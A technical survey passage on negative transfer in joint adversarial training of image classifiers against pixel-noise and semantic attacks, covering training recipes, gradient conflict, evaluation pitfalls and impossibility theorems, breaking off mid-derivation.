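# Negative transfer in joint adversarial training between l_p-bounded and semantic attacks, and why it occurs

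## The two kinds of attack, joint training and what counts as negative transfer

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier mislabels it but a person would not. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on pictures altered, within set limits, to make its error as large as possible. This protects mostly against the kinds of alteration used in training. Joint adversarial training uses several kinds at once, but the resulting network often resists each attack less well than a network trained on that attack alone. Negative transfer is a loss of robustness to one attack caused by training against another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, describe it as particularly acute when one attack is pixel noise of limited size and the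 other is a structured change such as a colour shift or a rotation.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights, and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on that image. Let S be the threat model, the set of changes an attacker may make. Adversarial training then looks for

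min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted change δ that hurts most. The outer minimum is the training: find weights for which even that change does little harm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The fast gradient sign method needs the least computation. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back into the permitted set after each one. A training step runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000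 random points each and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case a gradient-based attacker can find, though they tested only one kind of pixel noise.

### Pixel budgets

Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. An l_p-bounded attack changes these numbers while keeping the l_p norm of the changes within a fixed budget. The l_infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one number, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

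The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for l_infinity, 0.5 for l_2 and 12 for l_1. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so an l_infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) points out that l_1 attacks, by contrast, change few values and leave most of the image alone. An l_1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, which leaves nothing for the other 1,020.

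### Semantic attacks

A semantic attack changes an image in a structured way that keeps its meaning but may alter the pixels by a large amount. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) requires that people see the same object before and after the change, but that the classifier predict a different label. Most of the semantic attacks that researchers test belong to four families.

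Colour attacks are the most studied semantic attacks. Hosseini and Poovendran converted each picture into hue, saturation and brightness, then added one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, leaving the brightness unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 random pairs of numbers per picture. This search cut a standard network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' l_infinity-trained network from 87.3% to 8.4%. The second result is a practical reason to train on more than pixel noise. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the random search with gradient steps on the hue, saturation, brightness or contrast setting.

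Spatial attacks move the content of a picture. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) let the attacker shift the picture by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees. The attacker can try every combination on a grid of shifts and rotations because there are few of them. Other spatial attacks warp the picture smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber.

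Generative attacks use an image generator to alter the picture. DiffAttack, for example, encodes the picture into the compact internal code of a diffusion model, nudges that code until the classifier errs, and decodes the result. Researchers call such attacks "on-manifold" because the result is meant to stay near the set of pictures that are plausible under the generator. Some of these attacks set an l_p limit on the change to the code, but not on the change to the pixels.

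The last family, which is not sharply separated from the others, imitates ordinary damage such as fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Common-corruption benchmarks apply such damage without an adversary and report average accuracy. In the adversarial version, the attacker picks the damage, such as a particular fog pattern, that harms the model's performance most. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 17 semantic attacks, most of them of this kind, but also including a hue-and-saturation attack.

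### Mild to the eye, huge in the norm

The simplest colour change adds the same amount, here 0.2, to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture. The picture gets brighter, but people still recognise the object in it. The calculation below ignores values that reach the maximum of 1.

| Change to the picture | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Every value moved by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.7 | 96 |
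| Four black pixels turned white | 1 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Every value raised by 0.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 614 |

The brightness change is about 6, 22 and 51 times the three budgets, respectively. The middle rows show that the pixel budgets do not contain one another either, so robustness to one kind of noise does not necessarily bring robustness to another.

The mismatch arises because a norm depends on the size of each pixel's change, regardless of whether the pixels change in the same way. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, explain that a colour attack applies one function to all pixels. Pixels that matched before still match afterwards, which preserves edges and shading, so people tolerate a much larger change than if each pixel changed independently. Distance in red-green-blue values is also a poor measure of perceived colour difference. Rotation creates the same mismatch,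 and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight turn that people hardly notice but that produces a large l_p distance.

Semantic attacks reliably preserve an image's label, which is all "mild" means here, but people may still notice the change. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate real and attacked photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). People could tell all six attacks tested, three colour-based and three diffusion-based, from real photographs. Even the least conspicuous attack scored 1.1 points below the real photographs, while the study's tolerance was 0.2. The attacks had to fool a network already hardened against l_infinity noise, which may have forced cruder changes than usual.

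### Three recipes for joint training

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two basic ways to set up the inner maximum for several threat models S_1 to S_n. The average method attacks each image in all n ways and trains on all the results, so that it minimises the mean of the n worst-case losses. The worst-case method also runs all n attacks but trains only on the result with the highest loss for that image. Both take roughly n times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

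The third recipe picks one attack at random for each training step and runs only that one. If every attack is equally likely to be picked, the update points on average in the same direction as under the average recipe, with more noise but a fraction of the computation. Wang and colleagues warn that picking the same attack several times in a row by chance can move the weights away from a region that is robust to the other attacks, and their method instead chooses each attack by its recent benefit.

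The recipes are meant to improve different scores. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a given attack. Average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies over a set of attacks. Union accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set, so it can't exceed the lowest robust accuracy in the set. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, illustrate the difference using only pixel noise. They started with a CIFAR-10 network trained against l_infinity noise and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the data) with each recipe.

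| Robust accuracy, % | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Average | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 7.7 | 151 |
| Average recipe | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 52.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst-case recipe | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 42.2 | 466 |
| Sampling recipe | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 | 41.0 | 161 |

The starting network's average score of 38.5% seems tolerable, but its union score is only 7.7%. The recipes' average scores are indistinguishable, and the worst-case recipe does slightly better on the union score, which it optimises.

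Union accuracy is still measured against an attacker who picks one attack per image, but a real attacker could rotate the image and then add noise. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker blend rotation and noise, each at reduced strength, the accuracy of a jointly trained CIFAR-10 model fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

### Two comparisons under one name

Researchers use "negative transfer" for the outcome of two different experiments.

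One experiment compares a joint model with specialists, meaning models trained against a single attack and used as the baseline for that attack. Tramèr and Boneh worked out what a joint model without any loss would score. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their l_infinity specialist reached 91.4% on its own attack and their rotation specialist 94.6% on its own. A joint model that matched both would have an average accuracy of 93.0%. Its union accuracy could be at most 91.4%, and only if the inputs that fail under one attack also fail under the other. If the failures never overlapped, the union would be 86.0%, with no negative transfer at all. So a union score short of the better figure proves little, and the accuracies on the separate attacks have to be read alongside it. (Their best joint model scored 83.8%, below even the lower figure.)

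The other experiment compares one model before and after an attack is added to its training. In the table above, l_infinity accuracy fell by three to five points when l_1 and l_2 noise were added. Wang and colleagues ran a harsher version in which they trained an l_infinity-robust network for three epochs on one new attack alone, then recorded the change in robustness to all the others. Because this training no longer includes the old attack, some of the loss may be forgetting, which joint training would prevent by continuing to train on the old attack.

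The two comparisons can disagree. The l_1 accuracy in the table rose by nearly forty points, a large before-and-after gain, yet the network may still trail an l_1 specialist. Xie and colleagues define negative transfer as a before-and-after change, in which improving robustness to one threat degrades it for another, but they measure joint models against single-attack baselines. The specialist comparison is the relevant one for whether one network can resist both attacks, but a specialist devotes all its capacity and training to a single attack. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting even one strong attack takes a considerably larger network than ordinary classification does. A joint model could therefore fall short because it is too small, or because it has trained too briefly, even if defending against one attack does not inherently interfere with defending against the other.

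### Two gradients

Explanations of negative transfer often cite "conflicting gradients", which can refer to input gradients or parameter gradients, and these must be measured separately. The input gradient describes how the loss changes as the pixels change, with the weights fixed. It governs how sensitive the model is to an attack, and PGD follows it to increase the loss. The parameter gradient describes how the loss changes as the weights change, with the images fixed, and training moves the weights against it to reduce the loss. The calculation by Xie and colleagues concerns the input gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines gradient conflict in networks with several tasks as a negative cosine of the angle between two parameter gradients.

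A network with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the parameter gradient is (4, 1) for attack A and (−1, 1) for attack B. Their inner product is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3 and their lengths are 4.12 and 1.41, so the cosine of the angle between them is −3 / 5.83 = −0.51, which corresponds to about 121 degrees. The average recipe uses the mean of the two gradients, (1.5, 1), so a training step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.15, −0.1). To first order, this lowers the loss on A by 0.7 and raises the loss on B by 0.05, so the average loss improves while the model gets slightly worse against B.

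The averaged step raises B's loss because the two gradients conflict and A's is nearly three times as long, so it dominates the mean. Had the gradients been equally long at the same angle, the step would have lowered both losses. Yu and colleagues argue more generally that conflict is harmful only when it coincides with a large difference in length and with high curvature, meaning that the loss bends sharply along the step. Under high curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than the gradients indicate. Negative cosines between two attacks' gradients are therefore weak evidence of negative transfer unless the gradient lengths are also reported.

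Training on one attack at a time is riskier, as the same vectors show. A step on B alone moves the weights along (1, −1), which lowers the loss on B but raises the loss on A by more, so the average loss rises from the start. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how far the weights can safely move while training on one attack. The limit shrinks as curvature grows and as the angle between the new attack's gradient and the average gradient widens. Beyond 90 degrees, their guarantee no longer applies.

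### Why the strength of the test matters

Every robust accuracy in this field is an upper bound, because an attack that fails does not prove that no other attack would succeed. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing exact robust accuracy for l_p noise is NP-hard, and infeasible in practice, even for a single-layer network.

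In the worst case, gradient masking, the model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Tramèr and Boneh traced an example on MNIST, where most pixels are black. Networks trained against l_infinity noise learned a first layer that ignores any pixel value below a threshold. Noise within the l_infinity budget cannot raise a black pixel above that threshold. An l_1 or l_2 attack could, since it may change a few pixels a lot, but the gradient below the threshold is exactly zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Networks they trained jointly on l_infinity, l_1 and l_2 noise learned the same thresholding and appeared to resist all three, but attacks that use no gradients reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Masking hides negative transfer when it occurs in the joint model, but when it occurs in a specialist, it inflates the baseline and makes negative transfer appear where there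 may be none.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the usual safeguard. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, the third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Some of the four fail badly on certain classifiers, but in Croce and Hein's tests at least one always worked. The original covered l_infinity and l_2 noise. Croce and Hein added l_1 in *Mind the Box*, after finding that earlier l_1 attacks mishandled the limits of the pixel range and so overstated robustness.

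Semantic attacks have no test as well established as those for l_p attacks. A grid search over rotations is nearly exhaustive, but the strength of a colour or diffusion attack depends on how well it searches, so comparisons usually bound semantic robustness more loosely than l_p robustness.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses in a model. Croce and colleagues exclude from their benchmark any classifier that has zero gradients, behaves randomly or runs an optimisation loop when it classifies, because standard attacks can fail on these without the model being any more robust. Testing such classifiers requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Defences that use routing also need adaptive attacks. Routing sends each input to the part of the network meant for the attack it seems to carry. A hard switch between parts passes no useful gradient, and an attacker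 who knows about the switch can try to get the image sent to the wrong part.

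## Proofs that some attacks cannot be resisted together

An experiment can show that the networks somebody trained failed against the attacks somebody tried. It leaves open whether a larger network or a better recipe would have succeeded. A proof can rule out every classifier at once. Tramèr and Boneh gave such proofs for an artificial task in which the "pictures" are lists of random numbers. They call two attacks mutually exclusive perturbations if every possible classifier has an average error rate of at least 1/C over the two, where C is the number of classes. With two classes that is 1/2, which a classifier can reach without looking at the picture, by always giving the same answer. (With ten classes, always giving the same answer is wrong 90% of the time while 1/C is only 10%, so the definition has force only for two.)

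### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues on the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features. The strong feature x_0 equals y with probability p_0 and −y otherwise. The weak features x_1 to x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the sum of all d has mean yα√d and standard deviation √d, so its mean is α standard deviations from zero on the correct side.

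A classifier can therefore rely on x_0 or on the sum of the weak features, but each is vulnerable to a different attack. Noise with a small l_infinity budget barely affects x_0 but can flip the sign of every weak feature's mean. Noise with an l_1 budget of 2 can flip x_0 but changes the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem is that no compromise works. With an l_infinity budget of 2η and an l_1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2. The proof compares two groups of attacked inputs:

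- Take inputs with label +1 and subtract 2η from every weak feature, which the l_infinity budget allows. They now have the strong feature of class +1 and the weak features of class −1.
- Take inputs with label −1 and reverse the sign of x_0, which the l_1 budget allows. They too now have the strong feature of class +1 and the weak features of class −1.

The two groups have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any prediction that is correct for one group is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore sum to 1, and a stronger attacker can only lower them. The argument extends to any pair of norms l_p and l_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2.

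### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and give x_0 a mean of y and a small standard deviation of 1/α. The weak features are interchangeable, so a rotation or shift helps the attacker only by moving x_0. They model it as a rearrangement that sends x_0 to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. Against this attack and l_infinity noise of 2η, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), a bound that approaches 1/2 as N grows.

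The proof follows the same plan, but now the attacker has to make x_0 seem to have the opposite sign using only swaps of features. If the attacker swaps x_0 into a random one of the N positions, the effect of x_0 on any total over those positions stays fixed, while the random spread of the other features grows like √N. For large N, the result is nearly indistinguishable from an input with no strong feature, and an input whose strong feature had the wrong sign would look the same after such a swap. The attacker can therefore hide x_0 and then reverse the process for the wrong class, by moving into the centre a feature that passes for that class's strong feature. Both steps leave x_0 in one of the N positions, so the attack stays within its budget.

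For example, let d = 100 and α = 2. Then η = 0.2, the noise budget is 0.4, and x_0 has a standard deviation of 0.5. For label +1, the weak features sum to 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Accuracy, % | No attack | Every feature shifted by 0.4 | x_0 moved, 49 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sums the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | about 97 |
| Classifier that reads x_0 | 97.7 | 88.5 | about 0 |

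The noise moves the average sum from 20 to −20, which makes nearly every correct answer wrong. It moves the mean of x_0 only from 1 to 0.6, which is still 1.2 standard deviations above zero. Moving x_0 replaces only one of the hundred terms in the sum, but it makes the second classifier use a weak feature instead. There are so many weak features that the attacker can nearly always find one with the wrong sign.

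Neither classifier averages more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that no classifier can average much below 42.5% error, although one specialist errs on at most 8% of inputs under noise and another on at most 5% under moves. The best joint classifier's average error is therefore about 36 points higher than the average of the specialists' errors on their own attacks. The real networks they trained usually lost 5 to 10 points, so the toy task greatly exaggerates the effect even if it has the right mechanism.

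### Loosening the assumptions

The impossibility result depends closely on the attack budgets. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh cut the l_infinity budget from 2η to 1.5η and raised the l_1 budget from 2 to 3, with α = 2, p_0 = 97.7% and at least 200 weak features. They then constructed a classifier that resists both attacks on at least 65% of inputs. It adds 3 × sign(x_0) to a weighted sum of the weak features, and the total for an input with label +1 averages 7 when x_0 is correct. Flipping the sign of x_0 lowers this total by 6, however large the change to x_0, because the classifier uses only its sign. The l_infinity noise also lowers the total by 6, so either attack leaves an average of about 1, which is still on the correct side of zero. Classifiers specialized for one attack score above 95% in this setting, so a large loss may remain, though better classifiers than this hand-built one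 may exist.

A linear classifier, which takes the sign of a weighted sum of the features, could not have done this. Tramèr and Boneh showed that a linear classifier resists each of two l_p attacks if and only if it resists every blend of them, and in this setting a blend reduces every classifier to guessing. Impossibility results that cover only linear classifiers are therefore weaker evidence about neural networks. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, proved such a result for an attacker who moves x_0 and then adds full-strength noise of 2η. If x_0 can reach d/8 positions, no linear classifier does better than chance. They add that deep networks may do better, and the ones they trained on real pictures did.

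*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) shows that shift invariance can conflict with robustness to small perturbations, using just two pictures, a white dot and a black dot on grey backgrounds. Grey pixels have value 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier can separate the pictures with a margin, or gap between the classes, of 2. If it must also give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the average brightness, and the margin falls to 2/√d, where d is now the number of pixels. For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, that is about 0.06. An attacker can then make the classifier mistake the white dot for a black one by darkening the whole picture imperceptibly.

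Singla and colleagues proved the same for infinitely wide convolutional networks of a certain design, and the finite networks they trained behaved similarly. But the conflict comes from the type of classifier, not the task. A rule that finds the pixel furthest from grey and reports its colour also ignores the dot's position, yet an l_2 attacker needs a change of about 0.71 to fool it, whatever the size of the picture. The attacker does this by halving the white dot's strength and adding a black dot of the same reduced strength elsewhere.

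### Random rotations

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) studied random rotations rather than rotations chosen by an attacker. They changed the toy task so that rotation matters. Each weak feature has mean +2y/√d or −2y/√d according to a fixed pattern of signs, and a rotation shifts the pattern around x_0, which stays in the centre. They chose the pattern from a cyclic code, whose sign patterns are shifted copies of one another but differ in many places. When x_0 is nearly uninformative, the best classifier for unrotated inputs is right on at least 97% of them, but on at most 85% of randomly rotated inputs.

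Let p be the probability that x_0 matches the label. Kamath and colleagues proved that if a classifier has robust accuracy A against l_infinity noise of 4/√d, its accuracy under random rotation is at most (1 − A)p/(1 − p). Equivalently, if its accuracy under rotation is R, its robust accuracy is at most 1 − R(1 − p)/p.

This is weaker evidence for negative transfer than it seems. The proof also implies that no classifier can exceed accuracy p against the noise, and a classifier that reads only x_0 scores p against both attacks, because rotation does not change x_0. With p = 0.9, that classifier reaches 90% on both, and the theorem does not rule out 89% against noise for a classifier that gets 97% of rotated inputs right. With p = 0.6, a classifier with the same 97% can reach at most 35% against noise, but no classifier can exceed 60%. The conflict is therefore severe only when the best achievable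 accuracy against noise is already low. In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theorem and the gradual trade-off in their experiments.

Those experiments used four image datasets and included networks designed to respond consistently to rotation. Networks trained on a wider range of rotations were less robust to l_infinity noise, and rotations changed predictions more often in networks trained with larger noise. The first trend comes from networks trained without noise, which have almost no robustness at the usual noise budget anyway. The results below, for one network design on CIFAR-10, bear more directly on joint training. They use a noise budget of 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

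| Accuracy, % | Noise | Rotation | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.1 | 34.0 | 92.9 |
| Rotation only | 0.0 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Noise only | 44.9 | 33.1 | 80.1 |
| Both, at full strength throughout | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| Both, at rising strength | 36.0 | 61.4 | 65.0 |

The network trained on both at full strength trails the noise specialist by 12 points and the rotation specialist by 30. It also loses much of its ordinary accuracy, which suggests that it had trouble learning the task itself. The last row comes from a curriculum that widens the rotations and raises the noise budget each time the learning rate drops. It recovers about a quarter of each shortfall with the same network design, so at least that much of the loss came from the training schedule rather than from any incompatibility between the attacks. The test used only ten PGD steps, but a hundred steps gave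 nearly the same noise accuracies for the networks that were rechecked, so a weak attack probably does not explain the pattern.

Noise training alone left rotation accuracy almost unchanged, at 33.1% compared with 34.0% without it. Training on one attack after the other failed because the network forgot the first. A network trained on noise and then on rotations had 0.0% accuracy against noise.

### Rotations conflict with noise, but warps do not

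Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that two kinds of spatial robustness respond differently to training against l_infinity noise. They trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps, then tested them with spatial attacks. As resistance to noise rose, resistance to rotations and shifts tended to fall, in line with the theorems, while resistance to flow attacks, which warp the picture locally, rose steadily. The pattern held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs.

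To explain this, Sun and colleagues drew saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each pixel. Noise-trained networks depended mostly on a few pixels around the object's outline. Warp-trained networks also followed outlines, though less cleanly, while rotation-trained networks depended on pixels across much of the picture. Sun and colleagues therefore call the conflict between noise and rotation fundamental. The maps are evidence that the networks learned different features, much like the strong and weak features of the toy task, but they cannot rule out a network that uses both.

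Sun and colleagues then looked for the best compromise. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one goal without doing worse on another, and the set of such models is the Pareto front. Their method trains on four losses, one each for clean pictures, noise, warps, and rotations with shifts. It recomputes the weight of each loss at every step to keep the weighted losses close to one another. A setting fixes how much total weight the three attacks receive relative to clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 scores below are averages over several strengths of each attack.

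| Robustness score, % | Noise | Warps | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| Noise only | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| Warps and rotations combined | 12.1 | 83.6 | 41.0 |
| Average recipe | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Pareto method | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

Noise training raised the warp score from 9.3% to 72.3% without using any warped images, so transfer between pixel noise and a semantic attack can be strongly positive. The joint networks lost about 20 points against noise but only three or four against warps. We can't tell whether they lost anything against rotations, because the spatial specialist is a poor baseline there, having done worse on rotations than the ordinary network.

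Reweighting the losses gained about four points in total over the average recipe. This kind of Pareto front consists of the best models that one training method found, and another method may find better ones. The theorems set a limit that no method can pass, but only for the toy task.

### Budgets large enough to change the right answer

The conflicts so far involve changes that preserve the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that an l_p budget may also include changes that alter the label. A classifier is too sensitive if a harmless change alters its prediction, and too invariant if its prediction stays the same when the image has come to show something else. An invariance attack exploits excessive invariance, for example by turning a 3 into a 5 with few enough changes that a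 robust network still classifies it as a 3.

Their argument needs no statistical model. Call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for any picture, every other picture with the same label is closer than every picture with a different one. The l_p norms are not aligned: a slightly rotated 3 can be further from the original 3 than some 5 is. Let ε* be the distance from the original 3 to the nearest picture with a different label. If the training budget is below ε*, the network may still misclassify the rotated 3, because it lies outside the budget. If the budget is above ε*, the network learns to call the nearby 5 a 3. No budget avoids both errors. An aligned distance would be hard to find, since anyone who had one could build a perfect classifier by comparing each new picture with labelled examples.

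Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and researchers use l_infinity budgets as large as 0.3 or 0.4. They altered digits within these budgets and asked 40 people to label the results. With a budget of 0.4, an automatic method changed the label that people gave for 37% of the digits, and editing by hand did so for 88%. One published network was proven to have 87% robust accuracy at that budget, but it agreed with people on only 63% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was sound, but it covered digits whose correct label had changed. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

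*Fundamental Tradeoffs* explains why training on pixel noise cannot replace training on rotations or colour changes, and why too large a noise budget does harm. It does not show that a moderate noise budget conflicts with semantic training. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained on small rotations and shifts together with noise agreed with people more often than those trained on noise alone, though less often than an undefended network. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which l_infinity changes of 25/255 or 32/255, three to four times the usual budget of 8/255, altered what people saw. Over-invariance is therefore a more plausible cause of negative transfer on MNIST than in the standard CIFAR-10 experiments.

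Later work has reduced this trade-off but not removed it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training on both kinds of example at once, with invariance examples from a single algorithm, gives a competitive compromise. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022), Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh improved resistance to both kinds of attack by training the distances between pictures in the network's internal representation, though they call their results preliminary.

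### From the toy task to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh write that their theorems concern distributions much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics of images that share some properties with the toy features.

There is good reason to doubt that the strict result carries over to real images. In the toy task, the two attacks turn inputs with opposite labels into the same input, so no person or machine could tell them apart. But a photograph of a dog with noise of 8/255 does not look like a rotated truck. People label both correctly, which shows that a classifier can resist both attacks at budgets that preserve the label. The conflict in real networks must then come from something narrower, such as too little capacity, too little data, or training that learns the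 wrong features.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the closest training picture with the right label is at distance a and the closest with a wrong label is at distance b, then no pixel noise smaller than (b − a)/2 can change the answer. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) contrasts guarantees of this kind with the narrow robustness of adversarially trained networks, which can fail against noise only slightly different from the noise used in training. How much robustness is possible depends on how far apart the classes are, and in the toy task the classes overlap under attack.

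Tramèr and Boneh's two theorems cover every function from inputs to labels, including one that contains two complete specialists and a switch between them. If photographs behaved like the toy task, neither a better training recipe nor separate parameters could remove the accuracy loss, because the switch could not tell which attack had been used. For CIFAR-10, however, Tramèr and Boneh note that rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges, so a classifier could check for these and pass the picture to the rotation specialist or the noise specialist accordingly. That classifier would match the specialists' average accuracy and so show no negative transfer by that measure, although its union accuracy could still fall short. Their jointly trained network did not learn this rule, which they take as a possible sign of a limitation in adversarial training itself.

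None of these proofs covers colour attacks. The attack in the rotation theorem moves the strong feature, and the attack in the l_1 theorem changes one feature by a large amount, whereas a colour change alters all the pixels together without moving them. Xie and colleagues give a separate theorem for colour.

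## A calculation of what colour robustness costs the input gradient

A classifier that ignores colour changes has fewer ways to tell a dog from a cat, so it must rely more heavily on the ones that remain. Xie and colleagues formalise this idea by proving that, at a picture where the task depends partly on colour, removing all sensitivity to small colour changes raises the minimum input gradient a classifier needs. A larger input gradient makes small pixel noise more harmful.

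### Colour changes as directions

Let T_γ(x) be the image x after a colour change with settings γ, such as brightness or saturation, where γ = 0 leaves the image unchanged. Xie and colleagues differentiate T_γ(x) with respect to each setting at γ = 0. Each derivative gives the rate at which every pixel value changes as the attacker begins to move that setting away from zero. The linearised colour subspace V is the set of all weighted sums of these derivatives.

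For a uniform brightness change, every entry in the list is 1, so V is a single line. Adversarial Colour Enhancement (ACE), one of the attacks in Xie and colleagues' experiments, gives a larger V. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes how ACE replaces each pixel value using a curve made of straight pieces. With four pieces, a value of 0.6 becomes Ω₁ + Ω₂ + 0.4Ω₃, because 0.6 covers the first two quarters of the range and 40% of the third. Setting every Ω to 1/4 returns 0.6. A small increase in Ω₃ raises this value by 0.4 times that amount, raises values above 0.75 by the full amount and does not change values below 0.5. The four settings therefore give at most four directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 pictures.

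Now let g be the input gradient at x. A small change δ raises the loss by about ⟨g, δ⟩, the sum of the products of their entries. If the l_p norm of δ is at most ε, the largest possible rise is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ‖g‖_q is called the dual norm. For l_2 noise, the dual norm is the ordinary length of g, and for l_infinity noise it is the sum of the absolute entries. If δ must also lie in V, the largest rise is ε times the restricted dual norm:

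‖g‖_{q;V} = max of ⟨g, z⟩ over all z in V with ‖z‖_p ≤ 1

This is the picture's colour sensitivity. With l_2 noise, it is the length of the part of g that lies in V. Xie and colleagues' first lemma expands the two robust risks, meaning the average worst-case losses, for small budgets ε and η:

- Noise risk = average loss + ε × average ‖g‖_q + smaller terms
- Colour risk = average loss + η × average ‖g‖_{q;V} + smaller terms

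Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) had already used the noise expansion in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to show that adversarial training with small noise amounts to penalising the dual norm of the input gradient. On CIFAR-10, their networks trained with such a penalty had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained on adversarial examples.

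### The two minimum norms

A zero gradient would minimise both risks, but a classifier that never responds to its input is useless. Xie and colleagues therefore add a margin assumption: each picture has a task-relevant direction u along which the loss rises at a rate of at least some C > 0, so ⟨g, u⟩ ≥ C. They also assume misalignment, meaning that u lies partly inside V and partly outside it. Formally, the l_p distance from u to V is greater than zero but less than ‖u‖_p. Both assumptions need to hold only with positive probability, so they may fail for most pictures.

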